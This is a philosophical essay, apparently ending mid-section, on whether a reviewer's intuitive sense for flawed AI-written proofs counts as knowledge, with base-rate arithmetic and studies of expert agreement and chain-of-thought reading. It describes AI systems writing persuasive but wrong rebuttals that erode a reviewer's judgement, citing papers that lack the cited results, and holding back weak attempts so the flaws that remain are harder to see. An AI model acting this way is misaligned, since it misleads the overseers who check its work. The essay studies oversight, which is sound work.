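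Carter and Navarro describe two other ways of losing know-how, which they count as defeat. A gymnast named Viggo is criticised so unfairly by his idol that he forgets the steps of his best stunt whenever he thinks the idol is watching. The baseball player Chuck Knoblauch began to think about the mechanics of his throws and could no longer throw reliably to first base. Kearl (2023), in *Knowledge-how and the limits of defeat*, objects that defeat is a *rational* loss of knowledge. Someone who sees smoke and then learns that a film company's smoke machines have broken down nearby has a reason to stop believing there is a fire. Someone who forgets the smoke after a blow to the head has no such reason, and Viggo's case is more like this one because his nerves make him forget.

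### A rebuttal the reviewer cannot answer

Suppose the editor sends the reviewer's letter to the AI system that wrote the proof, and the system writes a six-page reply. The reply goes through the argument section by section, defends the bound in the seventh section, and suggests that the unusual order of the lemmas may have made a sound proof look suspicious. The explanation is wrong, but it reads well, and the reviewer can't find the mistake in it.

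Let us grant that she knew the proof was flawed when she wrote her letter. The reply contains both sorts of defeater. The defence of the bound counts against her verdict, and the remark about the order of the lemmas counts against the feeling on which she based it. If it persuades her, she no longer believes that the proof fails, so she no longer knows it. (Experiments can tell us how often people give in to persuasive wrong answers.)

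If she stays convinced, how much the reply should change her confidence depends on whether the system could have defended a flawed proof equally well. Suppose she was 95 percent sure the proof was flawed, and the system can produce a defence she cannot answer for 90 percent of sound proofs. If it can also do so for 60 percent of flawed ones, she should still be about 93 percent sure. If it can do so for only 5 percent of flawed ones, she should drop to about 51 percent, and keeping her original confidence would be stubborn. Her failure to answer is weak evidence by itself, because she never had a diagnosis to defend.

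The next morning, a bad step in another paper will presumably make her as uneasy as it would have the day before. Carter and Navarro would say that she still knows how to spot flawed proofs, even if she now doubts it. But Pavese's reply about Ana suggests that if the reviewer stops taking her unease as a sign of anything, she may feel it and pass the proof anyway. She would still be as sensitive to flaws, but could no longer use that sensitivity to find them on purpose.

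A long series of such exchanges could damage the sensitivity too. She might become self-conscious, like Knoblauch, and start monitoring her reactions instead of reading. Or she might treat the replies as feedback, since skilled people learn from criticism, as Ryle stressed. A reader who is told a hundred times, with plausible reasons, that a certain kind of step is fine will gradually stop noticing it. She would then have lost part of her skill by responding reasonably to her evidence, which is much closer than Viggo's nerves to what Kearl means by defeat. An editor who wants to protect her judgement should therefore record her verdict before she sees the system's reply, and later find out which replies were mistaken.

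### Telling someone how

Poston argued in 2016 that know-how also differs from knowledge of facts in how people pass it on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Mark knows that Turin is in northern Italy and tells John, who believes him, so John now knows it too. Mark also knows how John could swim and tells him, but John doesn't know how to swim just from being told.

Cath replies that Mark may have told John only how he could swim after some lessons, which is the wrong fact. Stanley gave the same kind of reply about the learner at the pool. The case of Mary, the amnesiac swimmer who would drown despite her recording, is a problem for this reply too.

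Another reply is that not all knowledge of facts passes from one person to another unchanged. A witness who saw a murder and a juror who only hears about it may know the same fact, but the juror doesn't acquire the witness's way of knowing it. If know-how involves a practical way of thinking of a method, we shouldn't expect someone to acquire that way of thinking just by being told about the method. This reply seems right, but it depends on the same unfinished account of practical thinking as the intellectualist's answer about the pool.

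Poston's contrast is also less sharp than it looks. With an honest guide, Charlie could learn to change a bulb from a page of text, just as a cook can learn to make an omelette from a recipe. Kearl describes much of our know-how as built from basic things we can do and information about when to do them. We can get that information by being told, but a swimmer also needs practice.

The reviewer's letter passes on something different. Suppose a second overseer, who has not read the proof, sees her message, "Something is wrong here." If she knows the proof is flawed and he has good reason to trust her, he can come to know it too, and can then hold the paper back or send it to a specialist. On the standard view of testimony, which Carter and Pritchard mention, he can't learn it from her if she is only guessing. To understand her message, he needs to know only which proof she means and what it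 is for a proof to be wrong. He doesn't need the sensitivity that produced her verdict, and the message doesn't give it to him, so he is no better at judging the next paper.

His knowledge is also easier to undermine. If he receives the system's six-page reply, he can't go back to the seventh section to see whether it still bothers him, so he can only weigh the reply against her reputation. If the editor asks for his opinion and he repeats hers, the editor will have two letters based on a single reading of the proof.

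He could acquire something like her skill if he read hundreds of papers alongside her verdicts and tried to predict them. Each verdict would tell him a fact about one proof, but he would have to develop the skill through practice. He would pick up her mistakes in the same way. If her unease really depended on the paper's length, he would learn to be uneasy about long papers.

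## Whether skill at spotting errors gives knowledge that this reasoning is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knew the proof was flawed when she wrote her letter. Two quick arguments seemed to settle whether she did. The intellectualist argument is that know-how is knowledge of facts and she used hers to reach the verdict, so she knows that something is wrong with this proof. The Rylean argument is that her skill isn't knowledge of facts and she had no other basis for the verdict, so she doesn't know.

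### The skill and what it produces

Suppose intellectualism is true. Then the reviewer's know-how is her knowledge that a certain way of reading is a way for her to spot flawed proofs. Now suppose she reads a sound proof this way and concludes that it is flawed. She knows how to spot flawed proofs, her know-how is knowledge of a fact, and she used it to reach her conclusion. The intellectualist argument is therefore invalid, because its premises are all true here but the proof has no flaw for her to know about.

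An intellectualist might reply that the overseer didn't use her know-how, because nobody can spot a flaw that isn't there. But then "she used her know-how" means that she succeeded in spotting a flaw. To accept that premise, we must already know whether she spotted a flaw or only suspected one, which is what we were using the argument to decide.

The Rylean argument fails because a skill that isn't knowledge of facts can still produce such knowledge. Good eyesight isn't knowledge of a fact, but it lets someone know that it is raining by looking out of the window. Seumas Miller (2022), in *Epistemic Actions, Abilities and Knowing-How*, distinguishes knowing how to make maps from making a map, and both from the finished map. Similarly, a detective's knowledge of how to solve crimes differs from the work of following a suspect, and from the solution, such as that Sutcliffe is the Yorkshire Ripper.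 The detective had the know-how before anyone knew the solution. Both quick arguments move from what kind of thing the reviewer's ability is to a conclusion about what it produced.

So siding with Stanley or with Ryle doesn't settle whether the reviewer knows that the reasoning is wrong. To make progress, we need an account of how a skill leads to knowledge of a particular fact, and philosophers on both sides have offered one.

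### Discovery as an exercise of know-how

Ryle would have rejected the Rylean argument. At the end of his 1945 address, he claims that knowing-that presupposes know-how. He says that to know a truth, a person must have discovered or established it, which takes methods, tests and criteria that people can use well or badly. For Ryle, a scientist is primarily someone who knows how to decide certain sorts of questions, and only secondarily someone who has found out many facts. She could know how to make discoveries without having made a particular one.

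This makes it natural for a Rylean to say that the reviewer discovered something. But Ryle claims only that knowing a truth requires know-how. Someone can use know-how to reach a truth without knowing it, as when a competent historian gets a date right because two mistakes cancelled out. Ryle's claim also looks too strong if know-how has to be learnt. As Miller points out, knowing that I have a toothache requires the ability to feel sensations, but not a learnt method.

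Ryle adds a second requirement, that a person who knows a fact must be able to use it. He imagines that he once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still reel it off from a list. If someone tells him how far Nettlebed is from Henley and he can't say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, we would say that he has forgotten the distance to Henley, or stowed it where he can't get at it. Ryle calls this "museum-possession", as opposed to "workshop-possession".

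The reviewer can act on her verdict by warning a colleague who plans to cite the paper, objecting to another paper that relies on the proof, and continuing to treat the theorem as open. If a revision changes only the fourth section, though, she has to reread the whole paper to find out whether it is any better, while the colleague who found the bad lemma can turn straight to the seventh. But he can do this because he also knows *why* the proof fails. Her inability to do the same is no reason to deny that she knows *that* it fails.

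### Skills as dispositions to know

In their 2017 paper, Stanley and Williamson distinguish skill from know-how and offer an intellectualist link between skill and knowledge. They say that being skilled at an activity means being disposed to form knowledge suitable for guiding it. A scientist who is good at assessing theories can know which of two is better, a trained detective can tell when a suspect is lying, and a good cook knows when the soup is ready. The knowledge changes with the situation. For example, a good talker's skill lets her know at one point in a conversation that she should speak, and a minute later that she should stop.

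They hold that a skill can manifest itself directly in knowledge and indirectly in the actions which that knowledge guides. Similarly, a vase's fragility manifests itself directly when the vase breaks and indirectly in a "Handle with care" label on the crate. On this account, the reviewer's skill would manifest itself directly in her knowledge that this proof fails and indirectly in her letter.

This supplies the link that the intellectualist argument lacked, but it doesn't make the argument valid. Just as a fragile glass can survive a blow, a reader with a disposition to know can read attentively and still form a belief that is false or true only by luck. We would have to find out whether the reviewer knew the reasoning was wrong to tell whether her disposition manifested itself on this occasion.

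Critics also doubt that skills are dispositions to know. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology I*, describes George, who reliably forms true beliefs about trivia questions. Each time, an evil demon gives him misleading evidence that he is wrong, so he never knows the answer, but he still seems good at trivia. The reviewer would be in George's position if the AI system met every correct verdict with a fluent rebuttal. Stanley and Williamson can say that George keeps the disposition to know and the demon masks it, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

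Pavese's other example is harder to answer. Someone who always consults and trusts a reliable maths app on his phone is disposed to know the solutions to maths problems, but he isn't skilled at solving them. An overseer who runs every formal proof through Lean is similarly disposed to know which ones fail, but she may have no skill at spotting flaws. To exclude such cases, Stanley and Williamson need to say how far the disposition may depend on things outside the person.

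In *The Epistemology of Skills*, Pavese objects that skills such as painting and archery are characteristically manifested in actions that the person controls. A painter can stop, adjust, or refuse the commission. Knowledge isn't an action, so a skill doesn't seem to be a disposition to know. Stanley and Williamson could reply that the skill is manifested indirectly, in the actions that the knowledge guides. But if a skill is manifested in whatever the knowledge explains, an onlooker's envy of an athlete would count as a manifestation of the athlete's skill. Pavese suggests that the account may suit epistemic competences, such as perception, better than skills proper. That is hardly an objection in the reviewer's case, because although she had to learn to notice flaws, as a painter learns to paint, the noticing itself is closer to perception.

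A related worry is that people can resolve not to use a skill. A retired referee who has resolved never to judge another proof, and who leaves unread any that reach him, is no longer disposed to gain knowledge about proofs, but he hasn't lost his skill. Stanley and Williamson could call his resolution another mask, but that is a little strained, because the resolution is his own settled attitude and not an outside interference. The problem is again less serious for the reviewer, because although she can decide whether to read a proof, she can't decide not to notice what is wrong with it while she is reading it carefully.

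### Answering a question on the fly

Habgood-Coote, in *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions*, proposes a compromise in which know-how produces knowledge. On this view, knowing how to do something is being able to work out answers to the question of how to do it while doing it. "Elsa knows how to calm people down" can mean that when somebody needs calming, she comes to know how to calm *that* person, even if she has no single standing piece of knowledge about calming people.

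On this view, the reviewer's know-how is an ability to work out, as she reads, how to spot the flaw in the paper in front of her, for example "by comparing this lemma with the last one". That answers a *how* question, while her verdict answers the question of *whether* the proof works. But Habgood-Coote allows that other sorts of knowledge may be abilities of the same kind. "Paula knows where the best clubs are" can mean that she is able to find out in whatever city she is in. Similarly, "The reviewer knows whether a proof works" could mean that she is able to find out about each proof as she reads it.

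Evan Riley objects that someone who doesn't know how to do something, but is willing to experiment, may well be able to figure it out. Habgood-Coote agrees that this is a hard problem and gives the example of a person who doesn't know how to fix a flat bicycle tyre but manages it using general engineering knowledge. According to Habgood-Coote, Stanley and Williamson face the same difficulty. Suppose a clever algebraist who has never studied analysis could tell, after a month with the textbooks, that the AI-written proof fails. He seems disposed to know that it fails, yet it would be odd to call him skilled at spotting such flaws before that month of study.

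Stanley and Williamson hold that people improve a skill by becoming disposed to know the relevant truths faster, to learn more of them, or to get better information. So they could reply that the algebraist has the skill, but to a very low degree. This reply is tolerable, though it blurs the difference between having a skill and being able to acquire one.

Replying to Habgood-Coote, Pavese objects that both accounts predict a skilled person's successes without explaining them, because they attribute her ability to find the right answer in new situations to that same ability. Habgood-Coote largely concedes this, but thinks it can still be informative to say how know-how is related to other states of mind. The objection means that we can call the reviewer's skill a disposition to know without learning when it works.

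### Telling by recognition

In *The State of Knowing*, Alan Millar thinks that knowing something is a state we reach by exercising an ability to *tell* that it is so. Someone who sees a rose in a vase and recognises it as a rose thereby knows that a rose is there, without inferring this from a description of the petals. Birdwatchers take in the whole look of a robin at once, and people see anxiety in a friend's face without first listing its features. This describes well how the reviewer came to be convinced.

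Millar says that we exercise an ability to recognise something only when we succeed in recognising it, so a false alarm isn't an exercise of that ability. Millar also likens recognising robins to reading, because a mistake in good conditions calls for an explanation in both cases. If someone who reads English well misreads a sentence, we look for a cause, such as a migraine or tired eyes. By contrast, nobody needs a special explanation when a pole-vaulter fails to clear her best height, because she fails at it often.

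The reviewer could have either sort of ability. If she misjudges a proof only when she is ill, distracted or new to the subject, her ability is like reading, and we can reasonably say that she can tell a flawed proof when she sees one. If she misjudges one proof in five even under good conditions, her ability is more like the pole-vaulter's. The radiologists who glimpsed mammograms for half a second certainly had an ability of this second sort, since their errors needed no special explanation.

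Millar also argues that people have these abilities only relative to a kind of environment. I can tell that something is a rose by looking at it if I am in a place where nearly everything that looks like a rose is one. If skilfully made artificial roses began to appear in gardens and vases without labels, I would no longer be able to tell a rose by ordinary looking, even if my eyesight and my way of judging stayed the same.

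Millar anticipates the objection that this account explains very little, because it explains knowledge by an ability to get knowledge. He answers that we can describe particular ways of telling in some detail. Anyone who wants to recognise robins, for example, must learn their colouring, the shape of the beak and how they move. We can't give such a description for the reviewer, because she doesn't know what she is responding to. Millar doubts that people need a view of how they know something in order to know it, but thinks that such a view does a lot to keep them sure. If I realise that I have no idea how I know that my keys are on the desk, I may stop being sure that they are there. So even if the reviewer knows that the proof fails, her knowledge is less secure than her colleague's.

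### If knowing a fact is itself an ability

Stephen Hetherington defends a more radical view, which he calls practicalism. He reverses the intellectualist claim that know-how is a kind of knowing-that, and treats knowing-that as a kind of know-how. As Habgood-Coote summarises the view, to know a fact is to have a bundle of abilities connected with it, such as the ability to remember it, assert it, and give accurate explanations that bear on it.

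If this is right, skill and knowledge of facts are not sharply separate, and the Rylean argument lacks a premise it needs. The reviewer has some of the relevant abilities, because she can assert that the proof fails and remember it next week, but she can explain very little. A practicalist might say that she knows the proof fails, but less well than her colleague does, which seems reasonable.

Miller objects that Hetherington conflates an ability, its exercise, and the result. Neither the mapmaker's skill nor the activity of drawing an accurate map is knowledge of what the map shows. Miller also argues that a child who can add whole numbers has one general ability, which she exercises in working out that 58 + 68 = 126 and in thousands of other sums. If knowing each sum were a separate ability, she would have thousands of abilities to add, and if they were all the same ability, knowing one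 sum would be knowing every other.

Hetherington could say that the ability to remember and use a particular sum differs from the ability to add. That seems fair, but then practicalism doesn't imply that the reviewer's skill directly gives her knowledge of her verdict either. She has been able to spot flawed proofs for years. Being able to remember, assert and act on the fact that *this* proof is flawed would be a different ability, which she could have acquired only by reading the proof.

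### What the verdict still needs

These accounts give us good reason to think that a skill *can* produce knowledge of a particular fact, whatever kind of thing the skill is. They don't guarantee that it has done so in a given case. Given what we have seen about luck and contrary evidence, it is reasonable to say that the reviewer knows that the proof is flawed if

1. she believes that it is, and doesn't merely suspect it;
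2. her belief is true because of her skill; and
3. she has no contrary evidence that ought to make her give the belief up.

The first condition requires outright belief, as before. In Millar's example, if I remember posting a letter, I would vouch for having sent it, but if I only notice that it is no longer among my things, I am more guarded in what I tell others. The reviewer was vouching for something when they wrote that the proof fails.

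The second condition comes from virtue epistemology, a group of theories that explain knowledge by a person's intellectual abilities. In *Skill in Epistemology I*, Pavese gives Ernest Sosa's example of an archer. A poor archer may hit the bullseye because a gust of wind carries the arrow there. A good archer may shoot an arrow that would have hit, but one gust blows it off course and another blows it back. The second archer shot with skill, but she didn't hit the target because of her skill. The same could happen to the reviewer. The bad lemma might make her uneasy, an elegant eighth section might reassure her completely, and an odd but harmless symbol near the end might then convince her that the proof fails. Her skill contributed to her first unease, but it doesn't explain why her final judgment was right.

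Even this may not be enough. Pavese reports Lisa Miracchi's variation on the case of the farmer who mistakes a dog for a sheep in a field that does contain a sheep. Annette makes the same mistake, but in her region sheepdogs always accompany sheep, so it is no accident that she is right about there being a sheep. Most people would still say that she doesn't know. The overseer who tracks length is rather like Annette, because she responds to something that accompanies flaws but isn't itself a flaw. To exclude her, we have to read the second condition strictly, as requiring that the weakness of the argument itself moved the reviewer, not something that accompanies it.

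In the third condition, contrary evidence includes evidence about the reviewer herself. Suppose the editor tells her that most of the papers she condemned last year turned out to be sound. This gives her a reason not to trust her conviction about the seventh section, even though it isn't evidence about the section itself. If she ignores that reason, her conviction probably isn't knowledge, even when it is correct.

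A cautious reader may say that the reviewer knows only that an error is *likely*, but she told the editor something stronger. "An error is likely" could have been true even if the proof had been sound, whereas her colleague's discovery showed that there *was* an error. The weaker claim does suit referees who are less than sure, and some philosophers, including Pavese, hold that degrees of belief can amount to knowledge. But it isn't necessarily easier to know. Whether an error is likely, given her unease, depends on how often she is right when she feels uneasy about papers like this one, and she can't find that out by reading the paper.

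### One skill at two journals

Suppose the overseer flags 80 percent of the flawed proofs she reads and 10 percent of the sound ones. She works for two journals and reads 1,000 AI-written proofs for each. At the first, 5 percent of the proofs are flawed, and at the second 40 percent are.

| | First journal | Second journal |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs that she flags | 40 of 50 | 320 of 400 |
| Sound proofs that she flags | 95 of 950 | 60 of 600 |
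| Flags that are right | 40 of 135 (30%) | 320 of 380 (84%) |
| Flawed proofs among those she passes | 10 of 865 (1%) | 80 of 620 (13%) |

Her skill is the same at both journals, and a flag feels the same to her at both. But at the first journal more than two thirds of her flags are false alarms, simply because there are so many sound proofs for her to be wrong about. If b is the share of proofs that are flawed, the share of her flags that are right is

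> 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.1(1 − b)).

So at the first journal, an error is not likely even when she flags a proof, and the more cautious claim that she knows an error is likely is false there too. She could know only that an error is more likely than it was before she read the paper.

These numbers illustrate Millar's point about the roses. She can tell a flawed proof by her unease only where the proofs that make her uneasy are nearly always flawed. That isn't the case at the first journal, and at the second, where 84 percent of them are flawed, it is the case only on a generous reading of "nearly always". For 95 percent of her flags to be right, about 70 percent of the proofs she reads would have to be flawed. At the first journal, she could reach 95 percent only by cutting her false alarms from one sound proof in 10 to about one in 450.

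These figures average over all her flags, but some of her reactions are presumably stronger than others. Suppose that 30 percent of flawed proofs and only one sound proof in 200 leave her completely convinced of a flaw, as she was when she wrote to the editor. Then about 98 percent of these strong convictions are right at the second journal, and about 76 percent at the first. It is plausible that her strong convictions often amount to knowledge at the second journal, but rather doubtful that they do at the first.

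Not everyone accepts that the other papers in the pile affect whether the reviewer knows a proof is flawed. At the first journal, she correctly flags 40 flawed proofs. Suppose that in many of them the flaw itself made her uneasy. Someone could say that she detected those flaws, whatever she does with other papers. The same dispute arises over the farmer looking at a real sheep among dogs he would have mistaken for sheep. Most epistemologists say he doesn't know that it is a sheep. According to Pavese, Sosa says of a similar case that the person has a basic kind of knowledge, which Sosa calls animal knowledge, but lacks reflective knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires him to judge skilfully that his first belief was true because of his skill. On Sosa's view, the reviewer could have animal knowledge of some flaws even at the first journal. That would do the editor little good, since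 neither the editor nor the reviewer could tell those cases from the 95 false alarms.

It is also somewhat unclear which pile of proofs counts. A proof may come from a system that makes mistakes in 5 percent of its papers overall but in 40 percent of those in the proof's subfield. Millar accepts that there may be no sharp line between good and bad environments for recognition, so sometimes there is no definite answer to whether a person has the ability. The pile can also change without warning. If the developers release a better version of the system and the share of flawed proofs drops from 40 percent to 5, the reviewer may stop knowing things that she would have known a month earlier, although she reads just as well and feels just as sure.

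### When the verdict is too easy

When nearly every proof is flawed, the overseer can be right that a proof contains an error without using any skill. Suppose that one step in a thousand is wrong, independently of the others. About 95 percent of proofs with 3,000 steps would contain at least one bad step. Someone who wrote "something is wrong somewhere" on every such proof without opening it would be right about 95 percent of the time.

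If the reviewer works through such a pile with her usual skill, a little over 99 percent of her flags are right, but mostly because 95 percent of the arguments in the pile are flawed to begin with. Similarly, an archer doesn't show much skill by hitting a target that fills most of the field. Under the second condition, her verdict counts as knowledge only if the weakness of *this* argument explains why she is right, and a record of 99 percent is poor evidence of that.

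Many philosophers would resist the suggestion that in this case she knows from the statistics instead. Millar thinks that knowledge takes more than a high probability, and that people who ask us a question could fairly feel let down if we told them outright that something was so when our best evidence only made it very likely. Someone who hasn't opened the paper can say that it very probably contains an error, but if he says that it does contain one, the authors are entitled to ask how he knows.

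"Something is wrong somewhere" is also weaker than the reviewer's actual verdict, which is that the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Many of the bad steps in a long proof will be slips that its author could fix in a line. The more specific her claim is, the less the frequency of errors in the pile can explain her being right. If she says the trouble is in the seventh section of nine, or that this proof is worse than the other four on her desk, she is unlikely to be right unless she has noticed something.

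### Does it matter whether she knows?

An editor deciding whether to hold back a paper may lose patience here, thinking he needs to know only the reviewer's error rates and how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. At the first journal, about 30 percent of flagged proofs are flawed, so holding back 135 of them catches 40 flawed proofs and delays 95 sound ones. This is worthwhile if passing a flawed proof is more than 95/40, or about 2.4, times as bad as delaying a sound one. It could easily be that bad if other people will build on the theorem.

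At the second journal, the editor should stop a flagged proof even if passing a flawed one is only a fifth as bad as stopping a sound one. Of the 620 proofs she doesn't flag there, 80 are flawed, so he should stop all 620 too if passing a flawed proof is more than about seven times as bad as stopping a sound one. If it is ten times as bad, he should stop every paper at the second journal whatever she says, but only the flagged ones at the first. Her verdict then affects his decision at the first journal, where her flags are usually wrong, but not at the second, where they are usually right.

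On the standard picture of rational action, people should maximise expected utility, and what matters is how confident they are, not what they know. Hawthorne and the intellectualist Stanley reject this picture in *Knowledge and Action* (2008). They hold that when a choice depends on whether something is so, it is appropriate to treat it as a reason for acting if and only if you know it. By this principle, if the reviewer doesn't know that the proof fails, she shouldn't treat "the proof fails" as a reason for holding it back, and neither should the editor, who has only her word for it.

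The principle has many critics. Schwarz objects that we often don't know which course of action will be best, and that we can reasonably do no more than choose one that is fairly likely to succeed and has fairly minor drawbacks. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, argues that people may treat something as a reason even if they don't know it's true. Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, points out that scientists appropriately rely on theories they believe to be false, because the theories are close enough to the truth for their purpose. Nobody can know something that is false, so knowledge can't be what makes relying on these theories appropriate.

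Another of Littlejohn's articles, *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action* (2009), describes epistemologists "lining up" to replace knowledge in the principle with some sort of justification. That change wouldn't help the reviewer much at the first journal, because on a reliabilist view, a belief isn't justified either if the process that produced it is wrong more than twice as often as it is right.

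A defender of the principle has a better reply: the editor's reason for pausing is that the proof has about a 30 percent chance of failing, not that it does fail. If he has kept good records, he can *know* that chance, so he acts on something he knows and also does what the expected-cost calculation recommends. This largely removes the conflict over pausing, but it relies on the editor's knowledge of the reviewer's track record instead of any knowledge the reviewer might have about the proof.

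Knowing, rather than just having a useful record, matters more for other things the editor might do. Once he knows a proof fails, he can stop checking it, tell the authors outright that it is wrong, and warn people who have already cited it. At 30 percent he can't properly do any of these, however bad it would be to pass a flawed proof, and can only hold the paper back and get someone to look for the flaw. At the second journal he is more tempted to treat the matter as closed, but if he rejects every flagged proof without a diagnosis, he rejects 60 sound ones.

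He also has to consider why the reviewer is right when she is. Her record comes from papers she has already read, and he wants to use it for papers that nobody has written yet. He has some reason to expect similar results on papers from next year's system if she flagged the flawed ones because their arguments were weak, but much less if she was like the overseer who tracks length.

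## How well people detect flawed AI reasoning

To find out whether the reviewer's record will hold up on next year's papers, the editor needs to know how she came by her skill. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when anyone should trust a professional's hunch. Klein had spent much of his career studying firefighters and nurses whose intuitions work, and Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuitions go wrong, so they expected to disagree. They mostly agreed, and settled on two conditions:

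1. The environment contains valid cues, which are features that regularly go with whatever the expert is judging.
2. The expert has had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

Experts can rely on cues without knowing what they are. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers then questioned them about particular babies and uncovered a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An editor could question the reviewer in the same way, asking about particular papers she has doubted rather than her method in general.

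Stock traders are worse off than nurses, because if public information could predict how a stock will do, the price would already reflect it. Yet traders may feel just as sure. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would turn out. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt that he knew. So the reviewer's conviction is not, by itself, much evidence that she meets the two conditions.

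Her profession counts in her favour, since mathematicians are on James Shanteau's 1992 list of occupations in which researchers had found real expertise. But Kahneman and Klein think expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and less skilled at others. Auditors may be very good with accounts receivable and much less good at noticing signs of fraud. The reviewer learnt on proofs written by people, and reading proofs written by machines may be a different skill.

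### Cues in AI-written proofs

The best evidence on whether flawed AI proofs contain usable cues comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four AI systems and received 39 solutions. Thirty specialists refereed them, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June 2026. Two or three referees judged each solution, which they knew only by an animal name. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning it needed minor revisions at most.

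The referees reported that the AI systems tended to work through the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and hurry past the hardest step, sometimes saying only that it followed from "standard arguments". The systems also cited papers that didn't contain the results they needed. One solution quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement the system had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. All three referees noticed. In another rejected solution, two inequalities on the first page were false. Doubling every length makes one side 16 times as large and the other 32 times, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

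These are good cues, and the first, that a hard step shouldn't take one line, is the one our reviewer would have passed on to a new referee. But sound AI proofs can look odd too. One correct solution proved things no mathematician would have bothered to prove, and was sometimes so pedantic that the referees lost track of the argument. Another contained an overview that one referee called misleading at best, though the proof didn't depend on it. In a third, a referee questioned a step that followed immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. A reader whose instincts come from human papers could easily feel uneasy about all three.

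Terence Tao has often talked about a mathematician's sense of smell for bad arguments. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that AI-written proofs can look flawless on the surface and that their mistakes may be ones no human would have made. If so, readers who developed their sense of smell on human proofs might miss some bad machine proofs and suspect some good ones. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an anomalous case as a mark of real expertise, but a machine-written proof can seem anomalous because it doesn't read like a person's work, even when it is correct.

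The coherence of an explanation is also a weak cue to whether it is right. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models carry out two technical tasks and explain what they were doing. When the models tuned a compiler, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When they adjusted the settings of a learning algorithm, their explanations were right more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. The experiments didn't test human readers, but they suggest that an overseer who relies on coherence will often be relying on something that doesn't vary with the truth.

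Cues can also go out of date. First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), ProofCouncil got nine right, GPT-6 Astra seven, and an open-weight system none. So how many of an overseer's flags are correct will depend heavily on which system wrote the papers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in mathematics, explains that the scoring had also changed. A wrong solution could now receive a negative score, because somebody has to read it, while a blank one scored zero. One system submitted nothing for five problems and got three of the other five right. If systems learn to hold back their weakest attempts, the flaws in the proofs that reach the reviewer will be harder to see.

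We can't tell from First Proof how many errors the referees missed, because their verdicts were the standard for what counted as an error. An earlier round gives some reason for caution. Sienicki and Sienicki report that one of OpenAI's attempts at first seemed likely to be correct, but OpenAI had to reassess it after criticism from experts and others.

### How far experts agree

Skilled readers of proofs can disagree about whether an argument is valid, which suggests that they aren't all responding to the same thing. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure ones to accept the argument, and those who rejected it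 were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when they were shown a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

Part of this is disagreement about standards. Every written proof leaves something out, and mathematicians differ about how much an author may leave to the reader. Two referees may see the same gap and disagree about whether it is an error or a step the reader can fill in. Under the test First Proof gave its referees, a gap called for only minor revisions if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

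Recent work on AI-written answers has found similar disagreement. In *GTBench* (2026), experts graded language models' answers to problems in graph theory, and the paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. One pair of experts had a kappa of 0.77 on one set of answers but only 0.48 on answers from models told to reason step by step. Another pair had a kappa between 0.52 and 0.57. If chance alone would make two judges agree half the time, a kappa of 0.48 means they agree on 74 percent of the answers.

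This disagreement limits how accurate the judges can be. If a proof is either valid or invalid, one of two judges who disagree about it must be wrong. Two judges who disagree on 26 percent of proofs therefore make at least 26 mistakes between them per hundred proofs, an average of 13 each. They may make many more, since both can be wrong about the same proof.

Some figures understate how well experts detect flaws. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two expert graders gave exactly the same grade to only 32.3 percent of 65 student answers. But two people who agree that an answer contains a serious mistake can differ over how many marks it deserves, so the figure is weak evidence of whether they would agree on a verdict of "valid" or "invalid".

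Researchers who want a clean set of answers usually remove disagreements between experts. *QEDBENCH* (2026) recruited 48 evaluators, gave each problem to two of them whenever possible, and had a third settle disputes. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for AI graders from First Proof's second batch and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. This is sensible for scoring a machine, but expert judgement is least secure on the discarded solutions, and an overseer at a journal can't discard them.

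### Reading how a model reached its answer

Current AI systems often write out their reasoning before they answer, and many overseers read this text to find out how a system reached a plan or conclusion. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such text influenced later ones.

The researchers chose a target sentence in a model's reasoning about a school maths problem. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept everything else the same, and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced the target. Participants then saw the reasoning with four earlier sentences marked and tried to pick out the only one of the four that had this influence. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of what the model wrote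 when that sentence was missing.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model went on to something else. Another marked sentence looks like the obvious choice, since it restates the problem, including the length of a sprint.

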